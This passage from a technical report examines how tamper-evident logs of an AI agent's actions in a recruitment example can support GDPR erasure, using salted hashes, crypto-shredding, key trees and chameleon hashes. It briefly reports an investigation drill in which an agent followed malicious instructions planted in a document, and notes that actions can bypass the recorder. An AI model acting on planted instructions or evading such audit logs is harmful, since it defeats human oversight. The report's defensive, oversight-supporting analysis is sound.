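Many of Rekor's entries contain only a hash of the signed file. The post acknowledges that anyone can identify the file if it is one of a hundred candidates, for example, because Rekor has no built-in salt. It proposes adding one, and replacing an entry with its hash when the owner of the address asks. Replacing the entry would preserve the log's proofs, but anyone who had already copied the log would still have the address. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version without the built-in search function. This makes casual searches harder, although the project plans a separate index that will cover signers' identities.

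Sigsum (2022), another transparency log project, warns against accepting large amounts of arbitrary data, because an operator who receives illegal material cannot remove just that material without invalidating the log and may have to shut down. A company that logs full CVs takes the same risk, since applicants choose what their CVs contain.

Merrill and colleagues designed their system to remove the e-mail addresses. It publishes a Pedersen commitment to each package owner's address, and each certificate contains a fresh commitment to the same address. The developer then proves, without revealing the address, that both commitments contain it. Signing and verifying each take less than a millisecond. An agent's log could use such proofs to show that two applications came from one person. But developers can no longer search the log for misuse of their own identity, because no two commitments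 look alike.

Valsorda's directory of encryption keys keeps that ability with a verifiable random function, a keyed hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. When a user leaves, the operator stops answering queries about their address, and outsiders can no longer tell whether the person ever used the service. But the operator still holds the key and can recompute the value for that address. Destroying the key would prevent this but would also stop lookups for every other user. A recruitment log doesn't need public lookups, so the company can give every field its own salt and delete a single salt without affecting anyone else.

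## Erasing records by destroying their encryption keys

Deleting a CV and its salt from a separate store erases them only if the company can reach every copy, including those on last year's backup tapes. Crypto-shredding avoids the need to track down those copies. The company encrypts the CV before storing it and later destroys every copy of the key, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. The method fails if a copy of the key or a readable copy of the CV survives.

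### From backup tapes to current guidance

The idea comes from *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996). Deleting a file from a computer usually left copies on backup tapes, and an operator had to mount each tape to remove them. Boneh and Lipton's system encrypted each file with its own random key before writing it to tape, and kept the keys in one file on the computer. Deleting a key made every taped copy of the file unreadable, even to its owner. Keys could also expire. If the system created a new key each month and kept only twelve old ones, backup copies more than a year old became unreadable automatically.

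The key file needed a backup too, but an unencrypted copy on tape would have preserved keys that were deleted later. So the system encrypted the key file with a master key that changed at every backup, and kept only the newest master key, which it stored away from the tapes. A deletion took full effect at the next backup, which meant within a day if backups ran daily.

In October 1996, Tim May objected that keys are data too, so the scheme only moved the problem, and that many internet providers would probably back up the disk with the keys. A mailing-list reply, *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996), preserves the remark. The objection is fair, although a few short keys are easier to control than a large collection of backup tapes. Perlman, in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, also considered it difficult to keep keys safe for a time and then destroy every copy. Perlman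 proposed an "ephemerizer", an outside party that manages the short-lived keys and needs only minimal trust.

The US standards agency NIST calls this technique cryptographic erase. Its current guidance is Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced the 2014 version. NIST's glossary entry *CE* classes cryptographic erase as a purge technique, meaning it should make recovery infeasible even in a well-equipped laboratory.

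In its July 2025 draft of the revision, NIST advised against the technique if sensitive data had been on the medium before encryption began. A company that starts encrypting an old plaintext log therefore can't rely on key destruction to erase the earlier unencrypted copies. In the draft, NIST also called for destroying all copies of the keys, and warned that this is hard to ensure when ordinary software manages them. According to NIST (2025), the final version accepts more types of key and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. BitRaser, a seller of erasure software, summarises the final text as requiring at least 128 bits of security strength and a detailed record of each erasure.

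NIST's guidance is mainly about whole storage devices. The draft recommended erasing an entire device over erasing part of it, because data can spread beyond the part being erased. An applicant's request always concerns part of a log, so the company has to plan for partial erasure when it assigns the keys.

### The steps for one record

For record 2, the CV, the process has five steps.

1. The software generates a random 256-bit data key, K_2, and encrypts the CV: e_2 = Enc(K_2, CV).
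2. It encrypts K_2 with a master key, M (engineers call this wrapping), and puts the result, w_2 = Enc(M, K_2), in a key store outside the log.
3. It writes a record, r_2, that contains the record number, the date and H(e_2), and adds it to the chain: h_2 = H(h_1 || r_2).
4. To erase the CV, the company destroys every copy of K_2 and w_2.
5. An auditor recomputes the chain up to the anchored h_8, which still matches because r_2 has not changed.

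Since r_2 contains only a hash of the ciphertext, the company can delete the ciphertext too. It should do so wherever it can, because the EDPB regards encrypted personal data as personal data. Destroying the key then protects the copies that the company can't reach.

Step 4 is difficult because last night's backup of the key store also contains w_2, and M can still unwrap it. The company can adapt Boneh and Lipton's remedy: create a new master key, wrap the surviving data keys with it, and destroy M. Only the wrapping changes, so the ciphertexts and the chain stay the same. If the company does this every week, old copies of w_2 become useless within seven days of the request, provided that M was never backed up.

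### Hashing the ciphertext or the plaintext

The software could instead put a salted hash of the CV's text in the chain. An unsalted one would survive the key's destruction and remain guessable. The company has to destroy the salt, s, along with the key, and the easiest way is to encrypt the salt and the CV together:

e_2 = Enc(K_2, s || CV)

Destroying K_2 then removes access to both.

| | Hash of the ciphertext | Salted hash of the plaintext |
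|---|---|---|
| Who can check the stored file | Anyone who has the ciphertext | Only someone who has the text and the salt |
| After the key's destruction | A surviving ciphertext still matches | Nothing remains to compare with the hash |
| Moving to a newer cipher | The new ciphertext does not match | The hash still matches |
| Proof of what the text was | Only if the record also fixes the key | Yes |

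The last row matters when the company is under suspicion. With AES-GCM, a widely used form of encryption, a dishonest company can prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to one document with one key and a different document with another. It could log that ciphertext and decide years later which CV to show the court. Adding H(K_2) to the record prevents this by committing the company to one key, and it reveals nothing useful because nobody can guess a random 256-bit key.

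Hashing the ciphertext suits a storage firm that has to check files it must not read. For a recruitment log that may have to serve as evidence until 2033, a salted hash of the plaintext is better, because it proves what the CV contained and lets the company change ciphers.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines encrypted content with a hash chain, Merkle trees and public anchors. The software records each agent action in eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rules checked, any human approval, what ran, its effects, the sources consulted, the code versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. It omits the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. In the job application, it would leave out the agent's notes in record 3 but keep the e-mail they led to.

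The full content goes into a separate store, encrypted when the operator turns on selective disclosure. The log receives a short record with a hash of the content and some readable details, such as the tool's name and the time. These records form a hash chain, and the software also groups them into batches called epochs, of 100 records in the main tests. It builds a Merkle tree over each epoch and links its root, M_t, to the previous epoch:

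R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))

The operator publishes R_t on a blockchain. An auditor who receives the key to one event can decrypt that event, compare its hash with the record, and follow the Merkle proof to R_t.

Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper's abstract overstates the added overhead by reporting roughly these totals, which include what plain logging already uses. Signing the anchor at the end of each epoch raised the 99th-percentile recording time to about 30 milliseconds. Anchoring 100,000 events, or 12,500 job applications of eight records each, would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers projected these prices from 100 transactions on a test network. None of the five configurations they compared adds encryption, so the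 figures leave out the overhead of crypto-shredding.

They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last event, which has no successor. Adding the Merkle trees exposed them all. Only the version with anchors revealed that an operator had created a second, internally consistent log.

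The investigation drills used three simulated incidents. In the first, an agent followed malicious instructions in a document. A text search of the plain log for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a query on the structured field returned only the correct one. A search for who had delegated the action returned 13 matches, also with one correct. In the second, an agent acted on the wrong computing environment, and the structured query removed one false match out of two. The third was a dispute between two organisations. Every version of the log contained the answer, but only the anchored version let an outsider verify it without trusting either side.

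The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they compared their system with plain text logs, not with an existing audit product. The search results are therefore more informative about the value of named fields than about hashing. The speed tests also used mostly synthetic data. The only real data came from five programming runs with 38 events, none of which involved an approval or a delegation.

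Bindschaedler and colleagues list six limits. Their recorder misses actions that bypass it, can't guarantee that records written after an attacker takes over the machine are genuine, and doesn't capture what happens inside the model or in messages sent by other routes. Anchoring stops when the blockchain is unavailable, and an operator can delay it on purpose. The anchors also cannot restore lost content. An auditor who finds the content of record 2 missing would have difficulty telling whether the company lost it, withheld it or lawfully destroyed its key.

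### Keys that the company can derive again

Agent Flight Recorder computes its keys instead of generating each one at random. It uses HKDF, a standard function that derives keys from another key and always gives the same result for the same inputs. A master secret gives a key for each epoch, which gives a key for each event:

K_t = HKDF(master, epoch t)

k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event i)

An operator can therefore give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. But deleting an event key k_(t,i) doesn't make the event unreadable, because anyone who holds the epoch key K_t can compute the event key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn about this and conclude that the operator must destroy or re-wrap the epoch's key material.

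The epoch key is itself derived from the master secret, so anyone who keeps the master secret can recompute the epoch key and the keys derived from it. To erase one CV under this design, the company would have to decrypt everything it wanted to keep, re-encrypt it under unrelated keys, and destroy the master secret. Even then, the log would contain a hash of the CV event's plaintext. The paper mentions no salt for this hash, so if little of the content were unknown, someone could guess the rest and check the guess against the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

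Independent random keys avoid the problem. Two other methods need less storage and still allow real deletion. Boneh and Lipton described a chain in which the system replaces the oldest key, k, with f(k), where f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The system can calculate every newer key from the one it holds, but none of the older ones. This suits deleting records by age, but not erasing one applicant's records on request.

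A company can handle individual erasure requests by deriving its encryption keys from a tree of secrets. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) applies this method to the long-term memory of AI agents. Each secret s is used to derive two more, H(0 || s) and H(1 || s), down to the lowest level, which supplies the keys. For eight records, the company starts with one secret. To forget the key for record 2, it computes and keeps the key for record 1, the secret above records 3 and 4, and the secret above records 5 to 8. It then destroys the original secret and everything else on the path to record 2, including that record's key. It can still obtain the other seven keys. However, all eight could be derived again from an old backup of the original secret.

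### aiAuthZ's retention scheme

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls and adds each decision as a row in a hash chain. When rows pass their retention period, the gateway deletes their encrypted content, marks them as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. The chain still verifies because each row's hash covers a digest of the content and the decision, but not the ciphertext.

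Kodathala's scheme has a well-designed chain, but it erases data by ordinary deletion. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, although the gateway destroys no key. A single master key encrypts all the sensitive columns and stays in use, so a database backup made before the redaction remains readable.

The digests stay in the log, and the paper mentions neither a key nor a salt for them. The only content hash it explains, used for signing users' messages, is plain SHA-256. If the audit log does the same, anyone could recover a short message by hashing guesses until one matches. Salting the digests and storing each salt in the encrypted columns would fix this without changing how the chain works.

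### When a record concerns two people

Suppose the referee asks the company to erase record 6, the reply, but the applicant suspects discrimination and wants it kept. If each person has a key, the software can combine the two keys in two ways, but neither resolves this conflict.

If a reply contains personal data about both a referee and an applicant, the system can wrap the record's key twice, once with each person's key, so that either key opens the reply. Destroying the referee's key then erases nothing, because the applicant's key still opens the whole text. Alternatively, the system can derive the record's key from both personal keys. Destroying the referee's key then makes the reply unreadable for everyone, and the applicant loses evidence because of someone else's request. If the applicant asks for erasure, the same two outcomes follow with the roles reversed.

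Giving each field its own key works better, just as separate commitments do, because the company can then erase the referee's name and keep the opinion. This fails if the opinion itself identifies its author, as in "I managed her for three years at the Lyon office". In that case, the company can write an edited version into a new record and destroy the key to the original. The chain will show when the edited version entered the log, but not whether it is faithful. Someone independent would have to compare the two texts and sign a statement before the company destroys the key.

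The difficulty grows with the number of people in a record. For example, the agent might rank 100 applicants in a single record whose key depends on all 100 personal keys. If each applicant has a one per cent chance of requesting erasure, the ranking has only a 37 per cent chance of remaining readable (0.99 to the power of 100).

Ameur and colleagues measured this effect in Linera, their system for agent memory, where the key to anything the agent writes depends on the keys to everything it had in view at the time. When the agent summarised whole conversation sessions, forgetting one per cent of the messages made 73 per cent of its derived memories unreadable. When it worked from four messages at a time, 3.8 per cent became unreadable. The agent can rewrite the lost memories from what remains, but an auditor needs the original ranking. The company should therefore give each applicant's row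 in the ranking its own key.

### One key per person, record or field

The table shows the number of keys for the example. The last row applies if the software separates the applicant's, the referee's and the recruiter's details within each record, which gives 13 fields. The figures for 10,000 applications apply if each application has a different applicant and referee.

| One key for each | Keys for one application | Keys for 10,000 applications | Effect of erasing the applicant's CV | Effect of a request from the referee |
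|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | About 20,000 | Destroys everything under the applicant's key, including the reasons for the rejection | Destroys everything under the referee's key, but nothing about the referee under the applicant's |
| Record | 8 | 80,000 | Destroys record 2, with the referee's details in it | Destroys records 2, 3, 5 and 6, including the CV |
| Field | 13 | 130,000 | Destroys the applicant's part of record 2 | Destroys the referee's details and leaves the rest |

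Giving each person a single encryption key is attractive because deleting that key is enough to answer an erasure request. But the French company may have to erase some of the applicant's data years before the rest, which a single key does not allow. Giving each record its own key solves that problem but works poorly for shared records.

Field keys are the best fit for a recruitment log. Even 130,000 of them take up only about four megabytes before wrapping. Their main drawback is that they require an index showing which fields concern which person. Without it, the company can't carry out an erasure request. An applicant's index entries could still be used to link the applicant to what remains in the log after the erasure, so the company has to delete those entries as well.

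### Copies and keys that survive

| What survives | Why destroying the key is not enough | Available reply |
|---|---|---|
| A backup of the wrapped key | The old master key still opens it | Replace the master key regularly and destroy the old one |
| Readable text in caches and search indexes | The key never protected these copies | Encrypt them with keys that depend on the record's key, or let them expire quickly |
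| Summaries and notes in the agent's memory | They have other keys or none | Track what the agent wrote from each source and erase that too |
| A key or text that somebody copied earlier | The thief's copy still works | Limit and log access beforehand; afterwards there is no technical remedy |
| Ciphertext under a cipher that later fails | It still contains the whole document | Use 256-bit keys and delete the ciphertext where possible |

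Agents make the third row a serious problem. Ameur and colleagues planted secrets in ten long conversations and had a language model write memories from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker program every stored file and all current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When each item or each period had its own key and the system destroyed the relevant one, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

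Ameur and colleagues also found that mem0, a popular memory tool for agents, wrote the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Search indexes are also risky because they often store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. An attacker can largely reconstruct the text from these numbers. Linera encrypts groups of embeddings with a key that depends on every embedding in the group, and rebuilds the group when one of them must be deleted.

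The company could use Linera for the agent's memory, but using it for the oversight log would destroy too much. The agent had the CV in view when it wrote the rejection, so erasing the CV would also make record 7 unreadable, even if the company had a right to keep that record for a legal claim. Linera's guarantee also does not cover the model's weights, information that the person repeated elsewhere, or secrets that an attacker obtained before the request.

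Over a longer period, ciphers become easier to break. Boneh and Lipton recommended unusually long keys because backups are kept for so long, and suggested applying triple DES twice. NIST no longer approves triple DES for encrypting new data. Re-encrypting the stored files with a stronger cipher protects only the copies that the company controls. The method used to encrypt, or wrap, the data key also has to stay secure. If the company wraps a 256-bit data key with RSA, a public-key method that a large quantum computer could break, an old backup of the wrapped key would be the easiest way to recover the CV.

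### Proving that a key is gone

A company cannot prove that it holds no copy of a key, because copying a key leaves no mark on the ciphertext. This resembles Zhao's result about oversight claims, in that one decrypted CV would refute the claim that the key is gone, but no number of failed attempts to decrypt it would confirm the claim.

A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them internally, can reduce doubt about whether a key was destroyed. Many of these modules can sign a statement that a key was created inside the device and cannot leave it in readable form, and can log the command that deleted it. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer then has good evidence that the key is gone from that device. But many modules also let their owner copy keys in encrypted form to a second device in case the first fails, so the auditor has to ask about every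 device and backup.

Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, the profile for disk-encryption engines covers the destruction of data keys and intermediate keys. It also lists archiving and recovery among the engine's tasks. A certificate is useful evidence that a laboratory tested the product's functions, but it does not show what happened to the key for record 2.

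With 130,000 field keys, the company would probably keep the master key M in the module and the wrapped field keys in an ordinary database. The module's log could then show that M had been destroyed, but it might not show whether the company had also wrapped K_2 with the new master key. If the module logs each wrapping, the auditor can compare the number of keys wrapped with the number of fields still in use. This check doesn't rule out a copy of K_2 that the software made while decrypting the CV.

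Splitting the master key among independent holders, as Boneh and Lipton proposed for their outside servers, reduces how much an auditor must trust each holder. If any two of three holders can reconstruct the key, destroying two parts makes it unrecoverable, even if the third holder secretly keeps theirs. Accidentally losing one part does no harm while the key is in use. The auditor still has to believe that two holders destroyed their parts, but the holders have less reason than the company to keep a rejected applicant's CV.

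The auditor can also restore an old backup on an isolated machine and try to open the erased record with every key the company still has. If the record opens, the erasure has failed. If it doesn't, the auditor has ruled out recovering the record from that backup with those keys, and can test the next backup.

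## Hash structures that allow authorised changes

Salted hashes, commitments and crypto-shredding all let the company delete a CV without breaking the hash chain, but none of them lets it put a different text in the CV's place. A chameleon hash allows this because the holder of a secret, called the trapdoor, can find different data with the same hash value. For everyone else, this is as hard as with an ordinary hash. Krawczyk and Rabin introduced the idea in 1998, and since 2016 researchers have used it to design "redactable" blockchains, whose contents authorised parties can edit.

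### Finding a second text with the same hash

The simplest chameleon hash has the same formula as a Pedersen commitment:

CH(m, r) = g^m h^r, where h = g^x

Here m is a number that represents the record, r is a random number stored beside it, and x is the trapdoor. A Pedersen commitment is reliable only if nobody knows x, but with a chameleon hash, an editor holds x by design.

Because h = g^x, the hash equals g^(m + xr). A second pair, m' and r', has the same hash if m + xr = m' + xr' modulo q, where q is the number of exponents after which the powers of g repeat. Solving for r' gives the formula that would also produce a false opening of a Pedersen commitment:

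r' = r + (m − m') / x mod q

This example uses the same small group as the Pedersen example, with remainders after division by 23 and q = 11. Here g = 2, x = 3 and h = 2^3 = 8. The original record is m = 5, with r = 4. Since 2^5 = 32 leaves a remainder of 9 and 8^4 = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 2, the hash is 9 × 2 = 18.

The editor wants to replace the record with m' = 9. The difference 5 − 9 is −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which equals 1 modulo 11. Then 7 × 4 = 28, which equals 6 modulo 11, so r' = 4 + 6 = 10. To check, 2^9 equals 6 and 8^10 equals 3 modulo 23, so the hash is again 6 × 3 = 18.

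In the job application, the company could use this method to replace the CV in record 2 with "erased on request" and store the new random number beside it. Hashes h2 to h8 and the anchored checkpoint would stay the same. As with a Pedersen commitment, the hash would reveal nothing about the CV once the company had deleted the CV and the old r. But the company could just as easily replace the reasons in record 7 with better ones.

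### Why one edit can reveal the trapdoor

Anyone who sees both the old pair and the new one can rearrange the formula to find x:

x = (m − m') / (r' − r) mod q

With the numbers above, this is −4 divided by 6. Modulo 11, that is 7 × 2 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3, the trapdoor. An auditor who saved record 2 before the edit and read the log afterwards could therefore calculate the trapdoor and edit records too. For example, the auditor could replace the record with m = 7 and r = 7, which also hashes to 18, or change any other record that uses the same trapdoor.

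Cryptographers call this problem key exposure. *P3CDA* (2026), a proposal for how drones can identify themselves, still warns that some classic chameleon hashes suffer from it. *Redactable Blockchain* (Ateniese, Magri and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to avoid it.

One is a hash that Ateniese and de Medeiros published in 2004. It stores two random numbers, r and s, and computes the hash value C as follows, where p is the number that plays the part of 23 above:

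C = r − (h^e g^s mod p) mod q, where e = H(m || r)

To replace m with m', the editor picks a new random number k and computes

r' = C + (g^k mod p) mod q

s' = k − e'x mod q, where e' = H(m' || r')

The two terms that contain x cancel, so h^e' g^s' equals g^k and the hash is still C. A reader of the log knows s' and e', but the equation for s' has two unknowns, k and x. Each further edit adds one equation and one new unknown, so the reader never has enough information to solve for x. The editor must never use the same k twice, because two equations with the same two unknowns would reveal the trapdoor.

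The second method works with any basic chameleon hash. The log stores r only in encrypted form, with a zero-knowledge proof that r produces the hash. Readers can check the proof without seeing the numbers from which they could compute x. In the more compact version, this extra data is roughly 600 bytes per hash on a modern elliptic curve, compared with 32 for a salt.

Even without key exposure, an edited record may be less secure than an untouched one. Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues (2025), in *Redactable Blockchains*, distinguish four levels of collision resistance. Ateniese and colleagues prove "enhanced" collision resistance, which protects a hash only until someone reveals a second text for it. After the company replaced the CV, an outsider might therefore be able to replace it again. Under "full" collision resistance, the strongest level, an outsider can at most restore a text already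 revealed for that hash. An oversight log would need this level, and auditors would still have to watch for restored old versions.

The quantum threat to Pedersen commitments applies here too. *AoNT Trap* (2026) reports that researchers are therefore developing chameleon hashes based on other mathematical problems.

### Rewriting by trapdoor holders

Ateniese and colleagues applied chameleon hashes to whole blocks of a blockchain. Bitcoin hashes each block twice, and they replaced the inner hash with a chameleon hash. The trapdoor holder can then change any block, or remove one by editing the next block to link to the previous one. In an agent's log built this way, the company could delete record 2 and link record 3 to record 1, leaving no gap in the chain.

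In tests with a modified version of the Bitcoin software, creating a block took hardly longer than usual, and editing one took around ten milliseconds for blocks of up to 2,000 transactions. These times exclude disk access. The two random numbers added 256 bytes to the block header, which is normally 80 bytes.

The edited chain contains no sign of the change. Participants who kept an old copy can compare the two versions, but those who join later cannot tell. Ateniese and colleagues present this as a feature of the design. Calandra and colleagues explain that chameleon hashes generally aim for this, by making the random number from an edit look exactly like an original one. That suits a system meant to hide where sensitive content used to be, but an auditor needs to see that a record was changed.

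Ateniese and colleagues later built a prototype with the consultancy Accenture in which every edit leaves a permanent "scar". The patent *Rewritable blockchain* (Ateniese, Chiaramonte and colleagues, 2018) describes a trusted party that can rewrite blocks in either a tamper-evident or a "non-tamper-evident" way.

### Access policies

A single trapdoor lets its holder change every record, which is far more power than one erasure request requires. In *Fine-Grained and Controlled Rewriting in Blockchains*, Derler, Samelin and colleagues (2019) instead attach an access policy to each item. The policy might require an editor to be both a data protection officer and a member of the legal department. The software creates an extra trapdoor for each item and encrypts it so that only people whose attributes satisfy the policy can use it. The right to edit record 2 then gives no power over record 8.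 Each attribute in the policy adds to the computation needed for encryption.

This limits who can edit but doesn't show who did. According to *Accountable Fine-Grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), editors in such systems can rewrite content anonymously, and a trusted authority has to hand out the editing rights. In the job application, that authority would probably be the company's own IT department, which could give itself any attributes it liked. The paper proposes a version that can hold editors accountable and needs no central authority.

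### Edits that participants vote on

Deuber, Magri and Thyagarajan (2019), in *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting*, use voting instead of trapdoors to authorise edits. Each block stores two Merkle roots, one for its current contents and one for its original contents. Anyone can propose an edit, and the participants who create new blocks vote for it by including the proposal's hash in those blocks. If the edit passes, the link to the next block no longer matches the current contents but still matches the original root. When software checking the chain finds this mismatch, it tests the link against the original root and looks for the votes.

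Their sample policy for Bitcoin allows an edit only to remove data, not to alter a payment or delete votes on other edits. An edit needs votes in more than half of 1,024 consecutive blocks, which take about a week to produce at Bitcoin's usual pace. Checking a chain of 50,000 blocks took less than three per cent longer with 5,000 edits than with none. The software also rejects a chain that is missing an approved edit, so participants cannot keep the old block in use.

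The design is better suited to removing harmful content from a public blockchain than to handling an applicant's request for erasure. During the vote, anyone can compare the old content with the proposed replacement, so the request draws attention to the data the applicant wants removed. The edited block also keeps an ordinary hash of the old transaction, so anyone who has the original can prove what was removed. If the original is short, others could recover it from this hash by guessing. Salting the hash and later deleting the salt would prevent this, but it would also make the proof impossible.

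### Redactable and sanitizable signatures

Redactable signatures let people remove parts of a signed record without invalidating the signature. A simple version works like the separate field commitments described earlier, except that the signer signs the list of salted hashes instead of putting it in an anchored chain. Anyone who holds the record can delete a field, but nobody can write new text into the gap. The signer can also name fields, such as the date and the decision, that must be present for the record to pass the check. The scheme needs one signature per record and stores 32 bytes for each removed field. If the company is the signer, the record still needs an anchor, because the company could sign a different version later.

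A sanitizable signature lets one named editor replace the text in chosen fields. *AoNT Trap* lists these signatures among the uses of chameleon hashes. The signer applies a chameleon hash with the editor's key to each field that may change and an ordinary hash to the others. The main overhead is therefore one chameleon hash per editable field. In many designs, outsiders cannot see whether the editor changed anything, but the signer can prove to a judge who produced a particular version.

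That would be useful if the provider's software signed the agent's records and the company could edit only the free text. The provider could then show that the company had rewritten the referee's opinion. But in common designs, the signer proves this with an earlier signed version, so someone has to keep the text the referee wanted erased.

### The Spanish proof of concept

The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, showed that a blockchain can keep running after an erasure even if some of its hashes no longer match. AEPD's *Proof of concept Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024) describes a private network based on the official Ethereum software. The network had two validators (nodes that approve new blocks), both running as virtual machines on one Windows computer. AEPD created several user accounts and two smart contracts (programs stored on the blockchain), carried out 19 transactions,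 and then erased one user's account address.

The address also appeared outside the transactions, so AEPD overwrote it with a constant value in the contracts' storage, the transaction receipts and the balance tables. Transactions sent by the user did not state the address, but it could be worked out from the signature, so AEPD overwrote part of the signature. Afterwards, a program for browsing the blockchain could display only 14 of the 19 transactions and gave an error for the others.

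AEPD made the change by putting the replacement data into a new version of the node software. Each validator that installed this version marked its new blocks to show it had done so. Once most of the last five blocks carried the mark, the nodes changed their databases. Ethereum normally introduces major upgrades in a similar way, called a hard fork. Meeting the legal deadline for answering erasure requests would require such an upgrade every month, or every three months where an extension was justified.

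The AEPD did not use a chameleon hash or repair the hashes of the changed blocks. The network kept running because each node relies on its own database and does not constantly recheck old blocks. An auditor who rechecked them would find the same kind of mismatch as in the log from which the company simply deleted the CV.

The governance was highly centralised. One entity held nine of the twelve roles that AEPD defined, including receiving requests, deciding on them and producing the new software. The nodes only had to check the new version, run it and purge leftover copies. One person acted as the central entity, so the test did not show whether independent operators would agree to an erasure or carry it out.

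AEPD calls the project a laboratory test that is not ready for production, and warns against designing a system first and making it lawful later. Its entry for an international award, *Global Awards Entry Form 2025 Spanish Data Protection Authority Entry 1* (2025), makes the bolder claim that the work "removes the alleged GDPR obstacle" to blockchain development. The EDPB more cautiously cites the Spanish work in a footnote as a sign that deletion is possible with suitable governance and design. Both bodies are right that erasure is technically possible, but the project did not try to preserve the blockchain's value as evidence.

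### Whether an editable log is still evidence

Suppose the company holds the trapdoor to its own log, and record 8 shows that the recruiter approved the rejection after four seconds. When the applicant sues, the company changes the time to nine minutes and computes a new random number that keeps the record's hash the same. The log still matches the checkpoint that the auditor has held since the day of the rejection. With an ordinary hash chain, the checkpoint would have exposed the change. *Epass* (2025), which describes a payment system, concedes that chameleon hashing to some extent "destroys the tamper-evident property" of a blockchain.

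Krawczyk and Rabin invented chameleon hashes partly to make a signature that would convince its recipient but that the recipient could not use to convince anyone else. They gave the recipient the trapdoor, so outsiders could never rule out that the recipient had forged the text. If the company holds the trapdoor to its log, a court has the same reason to doubt the log.

The doubt also hurts an honest employer, because Record 7 would do much less to justify a rejection if the employer could have written it the week before the hearing. The employer could destroy the trapdoor, which would turn the chain back into an ordinary one, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy, just as it could not with an encryption key.

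Ateniese and colleagues reply that ordinary users and attackers still cannot change the chain, and that trusted parties edit it only under agreed rules. This is a good answer when the threat is an intruder or a junior employee, but it does not help when the dispute is with the party that holds the trapdoor. *Mutable and immutable blockchains*, by the consultancy Consult Hyperion, distinguishes chains that are "mutable by consensus" from those that are "mutable by a dictator", and a log run by one company is normally the second kind.

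An outside auditor can still catch a dishonest edit by comparing the log with a full copy made earlier, but that copy also contains the CV. Ateniese and colleagues accept that old copies keep the erased information, but respond that an organisation that follows the rules will delete them. An auditor who deletes the copy also loses the evidence of any dishonest edits. An ordinary hash avoids this conflict because the auditor can detect a change by keeping only the 32-byte hash, without ever holding the CV.

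### Shared trapdoors, visible edits and outside approval

The company could share the trapdoor with an independent auditor. In the small example, the company might hold 5 and the auditor 9. Neither number alone reveals the trapdoor, but they add up to 14, and dividing 14 by 11 leaves the trapdoor, 3. Ateniese and colleagues describe how the holders can create their shares together, so that nobody ever has the whole trapdoor. The holders can then jointly compute the random number for an edit without revealing their shares to one another. Ateniese and colleagues expect this to become slow with more than about 200 holders, so speed should not be a problem for a company and its auditor.

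Sharing the key stops the company from editing alone, but it doesn't make edits visible. A related patent application by Ateniese, Chiaramonte and colleagues describes how individually untrusted parties can combine their parts of the key to edit without leaving a trace. Calandra and colleagues warn that holders could collude and nobody could detect it or identify them. *Redactable Blockchain* (Sartori, 2020) proposes giving the strongest share to the person the data is about. An applicant would then have some control over changes to their own record, but many applicants would lose their share long before they needed it.

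Marking edits visibly is a better safeguard, provided the editor cannot leave out the mark. One way to ensure this is to anchor an ordinary hash of all the random numbers in the log. Any edit changes at least one of these numbers, so the log no longer matches the anchored hash. Deuber and colleagues get the same result from the old Merkle root. In both cases, an ordinary hash outside the editor's control reveals the edit, but the auditor cannot tell from it whether the change was proper.

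Outside approval, such as the signed comparison of old and new texts suggested earlier for edited records, can answer that second question. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an edit followed a fixed rule without revealing the old text, although Calandra and colleagues note that such proofs are complex and take a lot of computing power. But approval covers only the edits the company submits. A company that holds the whole trapdoor can make other edits without asking, so approval needs to be combined with a shared trapdoor or visible edits.

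The table compares the options for a log that one company runs, assuming that an auditor holds an anchored hash of the log but no copy of the records.

| Design | Who can replace a record's text | What the auditor sees after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon hash, trapdoor held by the company | The company | Nothing |
| Chameleon hash, trapdoor shared with the auditor | The company and the auditor together | Only the edits that the auditor took part in |
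| Voting, as in Deuber and colleagues | The company, if it casts all the votes | The text no longer matches the original hash |
| Redactable signature with an anchor | Nobody | Which fields are missing |
| Salted hash, with the text in a deletable store | Nobody | Which text is missing |

Erasing a CV requires only the power to delete it. The last two designs give the company that power without letting it replace the CV, and they need no trapdoor that somebody could steal, misuse or be suspected of misusing. Sharing the trapdoor lets the auditor veto replacements, but that veto is unnecessary with a salted hash, which doesn't allow replacements. Visible edits and outside approval are also possible with a deletable store, because the auditor can sign a tombstone, a marker that shows what the company erased, when and on what authority.

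If every record has a random salt, the company can remove personal data that entered the chain by mistake without using an editable hash. It deletes the whole record and its salt, keeps the hash, and adds a corrected record at the end of the log. The same method works if the applicant asks for a correction instead of an erasure.

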